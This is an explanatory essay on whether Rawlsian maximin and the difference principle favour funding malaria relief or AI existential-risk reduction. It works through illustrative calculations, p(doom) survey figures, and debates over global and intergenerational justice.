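# Maximin and Rawlsian reasoning in the choice between existential risk and global poverty

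## The choice between preventing catastrophe and relieving poverty

A donor or government with limited money can spend it on people who are poor today or on lowering the chance of a disaster that would end human civilization. People defend both choices on the grounds that help should go first to where things are worst. The American political philosopher John Rawls gave this idea its best-known modern form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book about the institutions of a single society. The idea is much less clear when applied to charity and risk, because people in extreme poverty are among the worst-off alive, while human extinction is on most views among the worst things that could happen. Someone who wants to put the worst first could therefore support either cause.

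### What a donor can know about poverty

In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, 10.1 percent of humanity, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, the latest year with enough survey data. The Bank sets the line at $3.00 per person per day in 2021 purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, links life below that line to unmet basic needs such as food and shelter. By the World Bank's count, the total fell from around 2.3 billion people in 1990 to a projected 811 million in 2026, largely because of economic growth in East and South Asia. The decline has almost stopped recently. The projected rate for 2026 is 9.8 percent, and Mahler notes that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing.

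The Bank revises these estimates as new household surveys come in. Between March and September 2026, it lowered its count for 2024 by 22.5 million people, or less than 3 percent of the total.

Researchers also have a fair idea of what a donation achieves. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the American charity evaluator's list of recommendations, last updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life in 2022–2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for mosquito nets. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them children under five in sub-Saharan Africa, and protecting one child with the medicine costs about $7. Saving lives is only one part of relieving poverty. GiveWell's figures are modelled estimates, but many high-quality studies of nets and medicine support them.

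### Forecasts of a catastrophe from AI

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its potential, and existential risk is the risk of such an event. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse from which civilization never recovered would also count, as would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

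According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, generally refers to human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization. Because no such catastrophe has happened, forecasters have no past frequency to start from, and they share no standard method for estimating the probability.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For the period up to 2100, the median expert answered 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Without either assumption, the experts' figure was 2 percent by 2050. The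 institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares this with a 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which the institute describes as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, estimated the probability of a narrower outcome, extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Their mean estimate was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to the revised text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those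 answers with the answers an audience at Harvard gave to an adapted version of the question before the event began. The audience's mean was 50.5 percent. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, since the audience chose to attend.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field also found that many experts skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety, so working in the field is weak evidence that someone's estimate is reliable. The debate reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate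 breaks containment* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that another researcher at the company had put the chance above 10 percent.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. Most did not name an existential threat, according to the team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This finding is compatible with the 5 percent median, because a person can think a disaster 5 percent likely and still worry more about something nearer.

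The forecasts differ partly because they ask about different outcomes, such as extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity, and disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. But the disagreement is far too wide for wording to explain all of it. Whether the risk is 2 percent or 25 percent, a donor also needs to know how much a given sum of money would lower it, and none of these forecasts includes that figure.

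### Expected utility, maximin and Rawls's two ideas

Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an option can lead to outcomes with values *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, and their probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then its expected utility is

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ.

A person who follows the rule picks the option with the highest sum. If value is the number of lives saved, a 10 percent chance of saving 100 people is worth as much as saving 10 people for certain.

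Outcome maximin (short for "maximizing the minimum") is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Suppose one bet has a 99 percent chance of paying $1,000 and otherwise pays nothing, while another pays $1 for certain. Someone following outcome maximin would choose the certain dollar, even if the first bet had only a one-in-a-billion chance of paying nothing.

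Rawls's 1971 book is also the source of the original position and the difference principle. The original position is an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. Because none of them can bend the rules in their own favor, Rawls considered the principles they would agree on to be fair. He argued that they would choose, among other things, the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. The principle can favor an unequal society over an equal one. For example, it ranks a society where the poorest group has 12 units of income and the richest has 40 above one where every group has 10.

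Outcome maximin compares the possible outcomes of a gamble, while the difference principle compares the prospects of groups of people under different institutions. Someone can accept the difference principle and still judge every ordinary gamble by its expected utility. The two are easily confused, partly because Rawls used maximin reasoning to explain why people behind the veil of ignorance would choose his principles. The economist John Harsanyi replied that they would maximize expected utility instead.

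### A donor with 10 million dollars

A simple example with stipulated numbers shows how each rule applies to the same choice. A donor has $10 million and two options.

- Option A protects 1 million children from malaria. It lowers each child's risk of death by 2 in 1,000 and so saves 2,000 lives.
- Option B funds AI-risk work that lowers the probability of human extinction by an unknown amount between zero and 1 in a million.

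Option A resembles real programs. It costs $10 per child and $5,000 per life saved, and the second figure falls within GiveWell's range. Option B has no comparable real-world estimate behind it. If the risk of extinction from AI were 3 percent, roughly the Metaculus figure, then at the top of B's range $10 million would remove one thirty-thousandth of that risk. Nobody knows whether that is too high or too low. The range also excludes, by stipulation, the possibility that the work raises the risk, which a donor to a real project would have to consider.

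The expected utility of each option is calculated by counting each life saved as one unit, at first including only the 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of lives B saves is 8 billion multiplied by the reduction in the probability of extinction, which gives zero at the bottom of the range, 4,000 at the midpoint, and 8,000 at the top. The last column of the table adds an illustrative 80 billion future people who would live if humanity survived.

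| Fall in the probability of extinction | B's expected lives, people now alive | B's expected lives, with 80 billion future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 2 million (midpoint) | 4,000 | 44,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 88,000 |

In every row, Option A saves 2,000 of the people now alive. At the midpoint, B has twice the expected utility of A, even without counting future generations. The two options have equal expected utility when B lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 4 million.

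That verdict depends heavily on using the midpoint. A donor who sees an 80 percent chance that the money would change nothing and a 20 percent chance that it would have the full 1 in a million effect should expect only 1,600 lives from B and would choose A. These probabilities are consistent with the stipulated range. Expected utility requires a probability for each possible effect, which a range alone does not provide. The choice of unit matters too, though less. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person now alive would lose 40 in an extinction, A yields 120,000 years of life and B yields 160,000 at the midpoint, so B yields a third more than A instead of twice as much.

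The figure of 4,000 lives also averages over two very different results. Option B almost certainly saves nobody, but at the midpoint there is a one in 2 million chance that the donation prevents the deaths of 8 billion people. Option A almost certainly saves close to 2,000 children. Expected utility gives no weight to this contrast in itself. Many people find that hard to accept, and it is one reason they look for another rule.

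Counting future people widens the gap, because extinction would prevent their lives as well as end the present ones. With the illustrative figure of 80 billion future people, the midpoint value of B rises from 4,000 lives to 44,000, and reducing the risk of extinction by only 1 in 44 million is enough to match A's 2,000. The table ignores the descendants of the children whom A saves, and counting them would require a forecast of how population responds to lower child mortality. The wider gap also assumes that creating a happy life is good, which some philosophers deny, and that future lives would be good. If future lives would be bad on balance, including them lowers the value of B. If their combined badness cancelled the value of 4 billion good lives, B at the midpoint would be worth 2,000 lives, the same as A, and if they were any worse, A would be worth more.

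### Decisions to make before putting the worst first

This arithmetic gives no priority to the worst. A donor who wants to give it priority has to settle several questions first, and the answer to any of them can change the choice between A and B.

- What "worst" ranks. It can rank possible outcomes, with extinction near the bottom, or it can rank people, with a child who is about to die of malaria near the bottom.
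- Who counts. Rawls wrote about the members of one society. The children in option A are probably foreigners to the donor, and most of the people whom extinction would affect do not exist yet.
- How much probability matters. Under outcome maximin a one-in-a-billion disaster counts as fully as a likely one. Under expected utility it counts in proportion to its probability, and a donor can also take a position in between, giving bad outcomes some extra weight but not all of it.
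- Which outcome is the worst. Extinction is the obvious candidate, though a future that contained suffering on an astronomical scale might be worse than no future at all.
- What to do about a probability that nobody knows. The donor could take the midpoint of B's range, or its lower end, or could set probabilities aside and ask which choice would leave the most to regret.
- Whether the worst is the right target in the first place. Some people who speak of the worst-off care more about a threshold: that everyone should have enough to live decently, or that civilization should survive at all.

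## Deciding whether "worst" means the worst outcome or the worst-off person

"Put the worst first" can apply to outcomes or to people. A health minister following it could ask how badly each policy could turn out, or how the sickest or poorest would fare under each policy. Economists have called both rules maximin, and the two have the same mathematical form.

### Two formulas

Outcome maximin starts from a list of acts and a list of states of the world. A state covers everything relevant that the chooser does not control, such as whether a war breaks out. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of what happens when the chooser takes act *a* and the state is *s*, the rule picks the act that achieves

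maxₐ minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*).

Under maximin, the chooser takes the act whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls, in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), illustrates this with three decisions and three possible circumstances. The first decision would lose $700, gain $800 or gain $1,200. The second would lose $800, gain $700 or gain $1,400. The third would gain $500, $600 or $800, and maximin selects it because it is the only one that cannot lose money.

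The difference principle, treated as a rule of allocation, has positions in society where outcome maximin has states. If *w*ᵢ(*x*) is how well a person in position *i* can expect to do under arrangement *x*, the rule picks the arrangement that achieves

maxₓ minᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*).

The positions are broad groups, such as unskilled workers. Rawls measures their prospects by an index of "primary goods", such as income and wealth, which are useful to people whatever else they want. The principle does not require uncertainty, and would apply even if a government knew exactly who is poor and how poor they are.

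Rawls advised against using one name for both the difference principle and the maximin rule. He avoided calling the difference principle "the maximin criterion" because that name belongs to a rule for choosing under great uncertainty, and because it might wrongly suggest that his main argument for the principle assumes a very strong aversion to risk. He did, however, use the name for a principle of distribution in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), though he added that this principle and the rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later held that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle.

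### Institutions and single donations

Rawls wrote the difference principle for the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, including markets, property and the family. These shape people's prospects from birth. He saw no reason to assume that principles suited to the basic structure would hold in all other cases, and said they might not work for private associations. The economist Kenneth Arrow read him the same way in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), writing that the principles apply to the choice of institutions and not to each allocation of resources separately. A gift of $10 million is a separate allocation, so Rawls's theory does not require a donor to choose malaria medicine over AI-risk work.

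Some economists found this restriction too convenient. Harsanyi had objected to maximin with the case of a doctor who must decide which of two patients gets a scarce life-saving drug, and Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". In the postscript to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi replied that the case works just as well for a whole country, which must decide whether to give medical resources first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people must be involved before the principles of morality change. That question is fair if the distinction is only one of size, but Rawls was also distinguishing between kinds of decision, since a tax system affects the life prospects of everyone born under it and a single gift does not. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle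 and maximin rule of allocation*, agree with Rawls that the principle is about institutions but think he dismissed small examples too quickly. They argue that a case with two people can represent a type of society, such as one with or without social insurance.

A donor can still borrow the formula as a rule for allocating money, as long as nobody attributes the result to Rawls.

### Options A and B under each rule

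The borrowed difference principle ranks the malaria program (A) and the AI-risk work (B) by how much each helps the worst-off group, assumed here to be the children in A. A lowers each child's risk of death by 2 in 1,000. If a child who survives gains 60 years, this is worth 0.12 years per child, or about 44 days. B also helps these children, because extinction would kill them too, but even at the top of its range it adds only a millionth of 60 years, or about half an hour. A wins because it helps them 2,000 times as much. The billions of other people B protects don't affect the ranking, since they are better off than the children.

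This verdict depends on the children being the worst-off group. Suppose some prisoners in a labor camp are worse off still, though they would rather live than die. A does nothing for them. B very slightly reduces their chance of dying in an extinction, which adds a few minutes to their expected life. Because only the lowest position counts under maximin, those minutes would be enough to make B the better choice. Arrow pointed out that under maximin any gain to the worst-off, however small, outweighs any loss to people above them, provided the loss does not push those people below the level of the worst-off. His example was medical procedures that keep some patients barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them.

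Applying outcome maximin requires a list of states instead of groups, and three states are enough here. Value can be counted in years of life. If the 8 billion people now alive survive and have 40 years left on average, the total is 320 billion years. Suppose that extinction, if it happens, comes ten years after the gift. In that case, the 2,000 children whom A saves gain ten years each, or 20,000 in total. If humanity survives, they gain 60 years each, or 120,000 in total.

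| | Extinction happens whichever option the donor funds | Extinction happens unless the donor funds B | Humanity survives whichever option the donor funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 20,000 | 20,000 | 320 billion + 120,000 |
| Option B | 0 | 320 billion | 320 billion |

A's lowest entry is 20,000 and B's is 0, so outcome maximin favors A. The difference is one 16-millionth of what extinction would destroy. The middle column is the only one in which B prevents anything, and its probability is at most 1 in a million. But outcome maximin does not use probabilities, so B would lose even if the middle column were 99 percent likely, as long as the first column remained possible.

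A ranks higher here because its benefits arrive before the catastrophe, not because the children are poor. If the donor counted enjoyment as well as years of life, an expensive festival for rich people could in principle rank above both options, provided it took place before the catastrophe.

Nick Bostrom drew much the same conclusion in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people can never eliminate existential risk completely, because a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment. Every act therefore has extinction among its possible outcomes, and maximin favors whichever act would do the most good if extinction were imminent. In Bostrom's words, "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow." He used this to argue for a different rule, maxipok, which maximizes the probability of avoiding existential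 catastrophe. He adds in a footnote that the remark does not necessarily affect the principle of distribution that economists, following Rawls, also call maximin.

Rawls discussed a similar problem, a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or *n* and a cautious option that pays either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin selects the cautious option for every *n*, because 1/*n* is always more than 0, and Rawls accepted that at some point this becomes irrational. When *n* is a million, the chooser gives up a possible million to guarantee a millionth. He compared this with the objection that under the difference principle a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices cannot arise in real societies that also guarantee equal liberties and fair opportunity. That may be a good defense of the difference principle, but it does not help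 a donor who applies outcome maximin to extinction. The donor does face such a choice, because A offers a tiny guaranteed gain and B offers either nothing or 320 billion years.

### An option that makes extinction impossible

Suppose an option C made extinction impossible, though no real project could do this. Humanity survives in every state under C, so its worst outcome is a world with people in it, minus the resources spent on C.

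A donor who follows outcome maximin would accept almost any sacrifice for C, as long as C's worst outcome remained better than A's, which was 20,000 years of life, or what 500 average people have left to live. If choosing C killed everyone now alive except 501 people, who then lived out their normal span, outcome maximin would still rank C above A, even if the extinction C prevented had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. By expected utility, removing a one-in-a-trillion threat to 8 billion people is worth less than a hundredth of a life.

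The borrowed difference principle treats C differently because it uses each group's expected prospects. For the children in option A, C is better than malaria medicine only if it removes a risk of extinction greater than 2 in 1,000 (assuming that extinction would also take 60 years of life from each of them, and that C costs no more than the gift). If the risk is 5 percent, the mean Metaculus forecast, C gives each child three years of expected life, far more than A's 44 days, but A is better if the risk is one in a trillion.

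Outcome maximin gives no weight to cutting the risk of extinction from 99 percent to one in a trillion, but it puts cutting that risk from one in a trillion to zero above almost everything else. The rule can therefore support either ignoring existential risk or giving up nearly everything to end it, depending on whether one believes that an option like C exists. Bostrom argues that no such option exists.

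### Breaking ties, and how finely to describe an outcome

A beat B by 20,000 years of life out of 320 billion. A donor might reasonably regard that difference as too small to matter and describe the possible outcomes only as extinction and survival. The worst outcome is then extinction under both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

Leximin is the standard way to break such ties. It compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. Rawls stated a version for social positions, crediting the economist Amartya Sen. His "lexical difference principle" raises the worst-off group as far as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Mongin and Pivato explain that Sen wanted to avoid plain maximin's indifference between two arrangements when one makes some people better off and leaves the worst-off where they were. Rawls thought the lexical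 principle would rarely matter in practice, because an arrangement with large gains for the better-off could surely do something for the worst-off as well. The economist Eric Maskin later worked out a version for individual decisions, in which possible states of the world take the place of people.

Applying leximin to the donor's choice gives different results depending on how the same facts are described. The table below lists each option's outcomes from worst to best. The last row allows for extinction coming tomorrow, before either option has done any good.

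| Description of the outcomes | Option A | Option B | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (0) or survival (1) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Tie | B |
| Years of life, with extinction possible in ten years | 20,000; 20,000; just over 320 billion | 0; 320 billion; 320 billion | A | A |
| Years of life, with extinction possible tomorrow or in ten years | 0; 20,000; 20,000; just over 320 billion | 0; 0; 320 billion; 320 billion | Tie | A |

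Each description is defensible. Compared with the end of humanity, 20,000 years of life is negligible, but it is also ten more years for each of 2,000 children. Neither maximin nor leximin has a rule for how much detail to include, so the donor has to find one elsewhere. Leximin also ignores probability, as maximin does, so B would still win in the first row even if the chance that the donation prevents extinction were one in a trillion.

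### When each person's share is uncertain

The 44 extra days per child in option A, used in the calculation for the difference principle, are an average. About 2,000 children will live 60 years longer and the other 998,000 will get nothing. The calculation averaged over what might happen to each child before identifying the worst-off. A donor could instead identify the worst-off person in each possible state first, then average across the states.

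Mongin and Pivato point out that Rawls and his early critics overlooked this kind of uncertainty. They argued about a person who does not know which member of society he will turn out to be, and paid no attention to cases where society itself does not know how much each member will receive. If person *i* receives *x*ᵢₛ in state *s*, and that state has probability *p*ₛ, ex ante maximin gives a policy the value

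minᵢ (*p*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ᵢₙ),

and ex post maximin gives it the value

*p*₁ minᵢ *x*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂ minᵢ *x*ᵢ₂ + … + *p*ₙ minᵢ *x*ᵢₙ.

The ex post value is never higher than the ex ante value, and the two can rank policies in opposite ways. Mongin and Pivato show this with an example of two people, one of whom may fall ill or lose a job. Society can either do nothing or set up a form of insurance. The payoffs are gains and losses of money, and the bad state has a probability of 30 percent.

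| | Bad state (30%) | Good state (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, person at risk | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| No insurance, other person | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *No insurance, lower of the two* | −1 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| Insurance, person at risk | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Insurance, other person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Insurance, lower of the two* | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

Ex ante maximin compares the lowest personal averages, which are 2.5 without insurance and 2 with it, so it favors no insurance. Ex post maximin compares the averages in the italic rows, which are 1.45 without insurance and 1.7 with it, so it favors insurance. The two methods give different answers whenever the probability of the bad state is between 20 and 40 percent. A third method ignores the difference between people and states and compares the single lowest number under each policy. It favors insurance at any probability, because the lowest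 number is 1 with insurance and −1 without it. Mongin and Pivato consider this method too crude when society can estimate the probabilities.

They also show how to soften both methods. In place of giving the worst-off person all the weight, society can require each of the two people to receive between a third and two thirds of it, and then use whichever weights make the policy look worst. The better-off person now counts for something, and the bad state has to be more likely before insurance wins. With the numbers in the table, the methods then disagree when its probability is between about 36 and 44 percent. (Mongin and Pivato print a wider range, from one third to seven twelfths, but their own numbers do not yield it.)

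For the donor, the order matters if the rule compares individuals. Some children will die young in every state, whichever option the donor funds, because A does not reach every child or prevent every death. The worst-off individual in each state is therefore as badly off under A as under B, so ex post maximin ranks the two options equally. If the rule compares groups and the children in option A are the worst-off group in every state, both methods favor A. Rawls's wording fits the group version better, because he compared representative members of groups and, in the revised edition, required inequalities to be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". Gustafsson (2018) used examples to argue against the ex ante and ex post versions of the difference principle in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, and Chung (2021) replied in *On Choosing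 the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that his arguments fail.

Mongin and Pivato recommend a mixture of ex ante and ex post maximin. They imagine a fair coin toss that affects two people, each of whom ends up with 1 or 0. Under a shared policy, both get 1 or both get 0. Under a lottery, the coin decides which of them gets 1. Under a fixed policy, the same person gets 1 however the coin lands. They think an egalitarian should rank the shared policy first, the lottery second and the fixed policy last. Ex ante maximin ranks the shared policy and the lottery equally, because each person's expected value is one half under both. Ex post maximin ranks the lottery and the fixed policy equally, because somebody always ends up with 0. An equal mixture produces the ranking they want, with values of one half, one quarter and zero.

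Their example is about resources, and the ranking is much harder to accept if 1 means living and 0 means dying. The shared policy then has a 50 percent chance of killing both people, while the lottery always kills exactly one. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. Someone who cares about equality between people may prefer the shared policy, because the two people either both live or both die, but someone who ranks outcomes and considers extinction the worst would choose the lottery.

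## Deciding whether priority to the worst off crosses borders and generations

Rawls wrote the difference principle for a single society, and a donor who helps children abroad or people not yet born is acting outside that scope. He discussed other countries mainly in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) and later generations in *A Theory of Justice*, and he proposed a more limited duty in both cases. His critics reply that his reasons for helping the worst off at home also apply to people abroad and people not yet born.

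### Rawls's duty of assistance

*The Law of Peoples* sets out principles for the foreign policy of a just society. Rawls derives them from a second original position, in which the people behind the veil of ignorance represent whole societies, or "peoples", and do not know how rich or powerful their own is. One of the principles they accept is a duty to assist "burdened societies", which are not aggressive but lack the political traditions, the skills or, often, the resources they need to run decent institutions. The duty falls on "well-ordered" peoples, which need not be liberal democracies, but their governments must at least respect human rights and pursue the common good.

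Once a burdened society can manage its own affairs and sustain just or decent institutions, other peoples owe it no further assistance, even if it is still relatively poor. The difference principle has no such cutoff, so it favors the worst-off group however well that group is already doing.

Rawls thought political culture explains most of the gap between rich and poor countries. He cited Japan, which did very well with few natural resources, and Argentina, which had serious difficulties despite having many. He also relied on Amartya Sen's study of four famines, including those in Bengal in 1943 and in Ethiopia in 1972–1974. Sen found that food production had not fallen enough to cause a famine under a decent government. Rawls concluded that money alone cannot repair a burdened society, though he granted it is often essential.

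Rawls's other main reason is that peoples are responsible for their choices. Suppose two countries with just or decent governments start out equally rich and equally populous. One industrializes and saves more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. The same gap could arise if both countries start with fast population growth. In the first, women flourish in politics and business, and the population gradually stops growing. In the second, women have the same basic rights but freely hold religious and social values that keep population growth high. In either case, a global principle of equality with no cutoff would keep taxing the first country for the benefit of the second, which he found unacceptable.

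Both examples are set in a world where every people already has decent institutions. Rawls said that a global principle meant for the present world, with its "crippling poverty", is understandably attractive, and that a version with a cutoff might differ little from his own duty. So he objects to transfers that continue after the emergency is over, and this objection gives a donor no reason to hold back malaria medicine now.

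### The case for a global difference principle

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), used Rawls's theory to argue for a global difference principle. Beitz thought that even if every country lived entirely off its own labor and resources, countries with plentiful resources would owe something to countries without them. He argued that once trade connects countries, they take part in one system of cooperation, which should benefit the worst-off as much as possible, as Rawls required within a single society.

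A related argument starts from Rawls's view that nobody deserves to be born talented or into a rich family, so these accidents should not by themselves determine a person's share of income and wealth. Being born in Norway rather than Niger is just as much an accident, and it usually matters more.

Thomas Pogge added the argument that if shared institutions help to keep people poor, those institutions need their own principle of justice. Pilapil (2019), in *John Rawls and distributive justice in a globalizing world*, uses Pogge's term "explanatory nationalism" for the belief that the causes of severe poverty lie inside the countries where it occurs. Pilapil thinks Rawls made this mistake, because he gave little weight to trade rules, the consumption of rich countries and the legacy of colonialism. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, Pogge also objects that Rawls's second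 original position represents peoples rather than persons, and that burdened societies, which need the help, have no representative in it.

Samuel Freeman defends Rawls in *The Law of Peoples* (2007), a chapter with the same title as Rawls's book, by arguing that cooperation within a society differs in kind from trade between societies. People cannot opt out of their society's laws, and without a society they would have no property, schooling or even language, whereas countries can survive without most of their foreign trade. The difference principle is also meant to guide legislators who design property, contract and tax law. The world has no legislature to follow it and no single property system to which it could apply.

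Freeman considers three ways around this. Rich countries could transfer money to poor ones, but that would only reallocate existing wealth, while the difference principle is about the rules under which people produce and own it. Each government could design its own economy to benefit the worst-off people in the world, but it has no control over the laws under which those people live. Or the principle could cover only global institutions, such as trade agreements, but then it would govern a small part of the world's wealth. When Freeman wrote, the United States exported 11 percent of its product and imported 13 to 14 percent of what it consumed. These percentages are weaker evidence than he suggests, since trade that is minor for the United States can make up much of a poor country's income.

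Pilapil connects Freeman's view with Thomas Nagel's argument that a state can force its citizens to share their wealth, but only a world state could force countries to do so. Pilapil answers that a coercive global structure already exists, however crude, and that it unjustly harms the poor. If Freeman and Nagel are right that nobody can enforce a global difference principle, it would be hard to carry out today, but the people at the bottom could still have a claim to better institutions. Freeman allows that a partial global principle might become appropriate if international institutions grew extensive enough.

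### Whether assistance can do the work of a distributive principle

Rawls offered assistance in place of a global difference principle. Hinsch (2001), in *Global Distributive Justice*, argues that neither can replace the other because they respond to different claims. Assistance meets needs. In Germany, for example, a poor man who has no black suit for a relative's funeral has a legally enforceable claim to one from the state, but not to one as expensive as his cousins'. The difference principle applies among people whose special needs have already been met and who start with equal claims to what they produce together. It requires a reason for every remaining inequality, even if nobody is in want. Hinsch therefore wants both, with needs met first and a principle of distribution applied to what remains.

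He also disputes Rawls's two-country examples. Rawls mentions no trade between the countries, so they might as well be islands thousands of miles apart. Few people think the difference principle applies to strangers who have never cooperated, so it is not surprising that a tax seems unfair in these cases. If the countries do trade, the harder-working one may deserve to be richer, but it does not necessarily deserve everything it earns, because its income also depends on prices and demand in the other country.

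A global difference principle could respect that kind of desert, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without any tax, the thrifty country has 100 units of wealth and the leisurely one has 50. A tax that made them equal would discourage so much work that each would have 60. A moderate tax would leave the thrifty country with 80 and the leisurely one with 65. The difference principle selects the moderate tax, and the thrifty country is still richer.

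Hinsch's most persuasive point is that treating children fairly may require giving their parents more than the parents deserve. Parents who chose a slower economy may deserve to be poorer, but their decision also determines what their children start with, and the children had no part in it. Hinsch allows that children who grow up to share their parents' beliefs may have no claim to compensation, but this exception cannot apply to small children such as those in option A.

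### A rich-country donor and option A

None of these writers gives a rich-country donor a reason to refuse option A, the malaria program, but they describe the gift differently.

For Rawls, assistance is a duty of peoples, so it falls first on governments. Freeman stresses that it is a duty of justice, not charity, and that it includes meeting basic needs. He infers that a rich country should fulfill it before applying the difference principle to its own citizens. A government could therefore count option A toward this duty, though it should also ask whether the program helps the recipient country run its own health service. In Rawls's theory, a private donor has a separate duty of mutual aid, which individuals owe to everyone in the world. That duty supports A, but also option B, the AI-risk work, because people whom a catastrophe might kill are in danger too. Rawls gives no formula for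 choosing between the two options.

Beitz and Pogge want to reform institutions, which a single gift does not do. Their principle might favor a campaign for fairer trade rules over both A and B. Still, if global institutions harm the poor, as Pilapil argues, a donor who funds A helps repair an injustice. The same reasoning could support B if companies in rich countries are exposing everyone else to a risk of extinction without their consent.

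In Hinsch's scheme, A comes first because a child at risk of malaria has an urgent need. After that, the priority is less clear, because his global difference principle would raise the wealth of the poorest society, which may not contain the worst-off people. A donor who wants to help the worst-off individuals would need a principle that ranks people directly.

The dispute about borders is therefore mostly about what rich countries would owe once people no longer died of cheaply preventable diseases. Tasioulas takes a middle position in *Global justice without end?*. He agrees with Rawls that assistance should have a cutoff but thinks Rawls set it too low.

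### The just savings principle

Poor foreigners can trade with the donor's country and make demands on it, but later generations can do neither, and nothing they do will benefit people who are already dead. In *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*, Pontin (2019) traces Rawls's thinking on this to Immanuel Kant, who compared history to a building that many generations work on and only the last gets to live in.

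Because benefits flow only from earlier generations to later ones, the difference principle can forbid saving even when later generations would gain more than the savers lose. Suppose each of two generations would have 10 units of wealth if the first saved nothing. If the first saves 2 units and invests them well, it has 8 and the second has 15. The worst-off generation has 10 units without saving and 8 with it, so the principle forbids saving. If every generation had followed the principle, people would never have escaped their original poverty.

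Rawls therefore proposed a separate just savings principle. Each generation must save enough for its successors to establish just institutions. Once these exist, net saving can fall to zero, and a generation only has to maintain what it inherited. Rawls wanted to avoid the extreme saving that some utilitarian economics demands. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* cites a model by Arrow in which maximizing welfare across generations requires people to save at least two thirds of what they produce. Arrow considered this an unacceptable strain.

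The savings principle was hard to derive from the original position. Rawls assumed that the people there all belong to the same generation, without knowing which, and look after their own interests. Such people would save nothing, because their ancestors have either saved or not, and no decision they make can change that. At first Rawls solved the problem by assuming that they represent families and care about their descendants.

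Jane English, a philosopher who had studied with Rawls, criticized this solution in *Justice Between Generations* (1977). An essay about her paper, *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, lists her objections. Rawls had wanted to assume as little as possible about what people in the original position feel, but this solution assumed they feel family affection. He did not say how strong it was, so nobody could tell whether they would starve to send their children to college or just buy a cheaper car. She also pointed out that some people have no children.

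English proposed that the original position should include people from different generations, none of whom know when they live. They would want earlier generations to save, since they might live later. So that poor early generations would not make sacrifices for rich later ones, only the best-off members of a generation would have to save, and only for the worst-off members of later generations, after doing all they could for the worst-off of their own time. She expected this to produce slow progress, partly because a generation can help its successors a lot by recording its knowledge and maintaining its machines, which takes far less work than creating them again.

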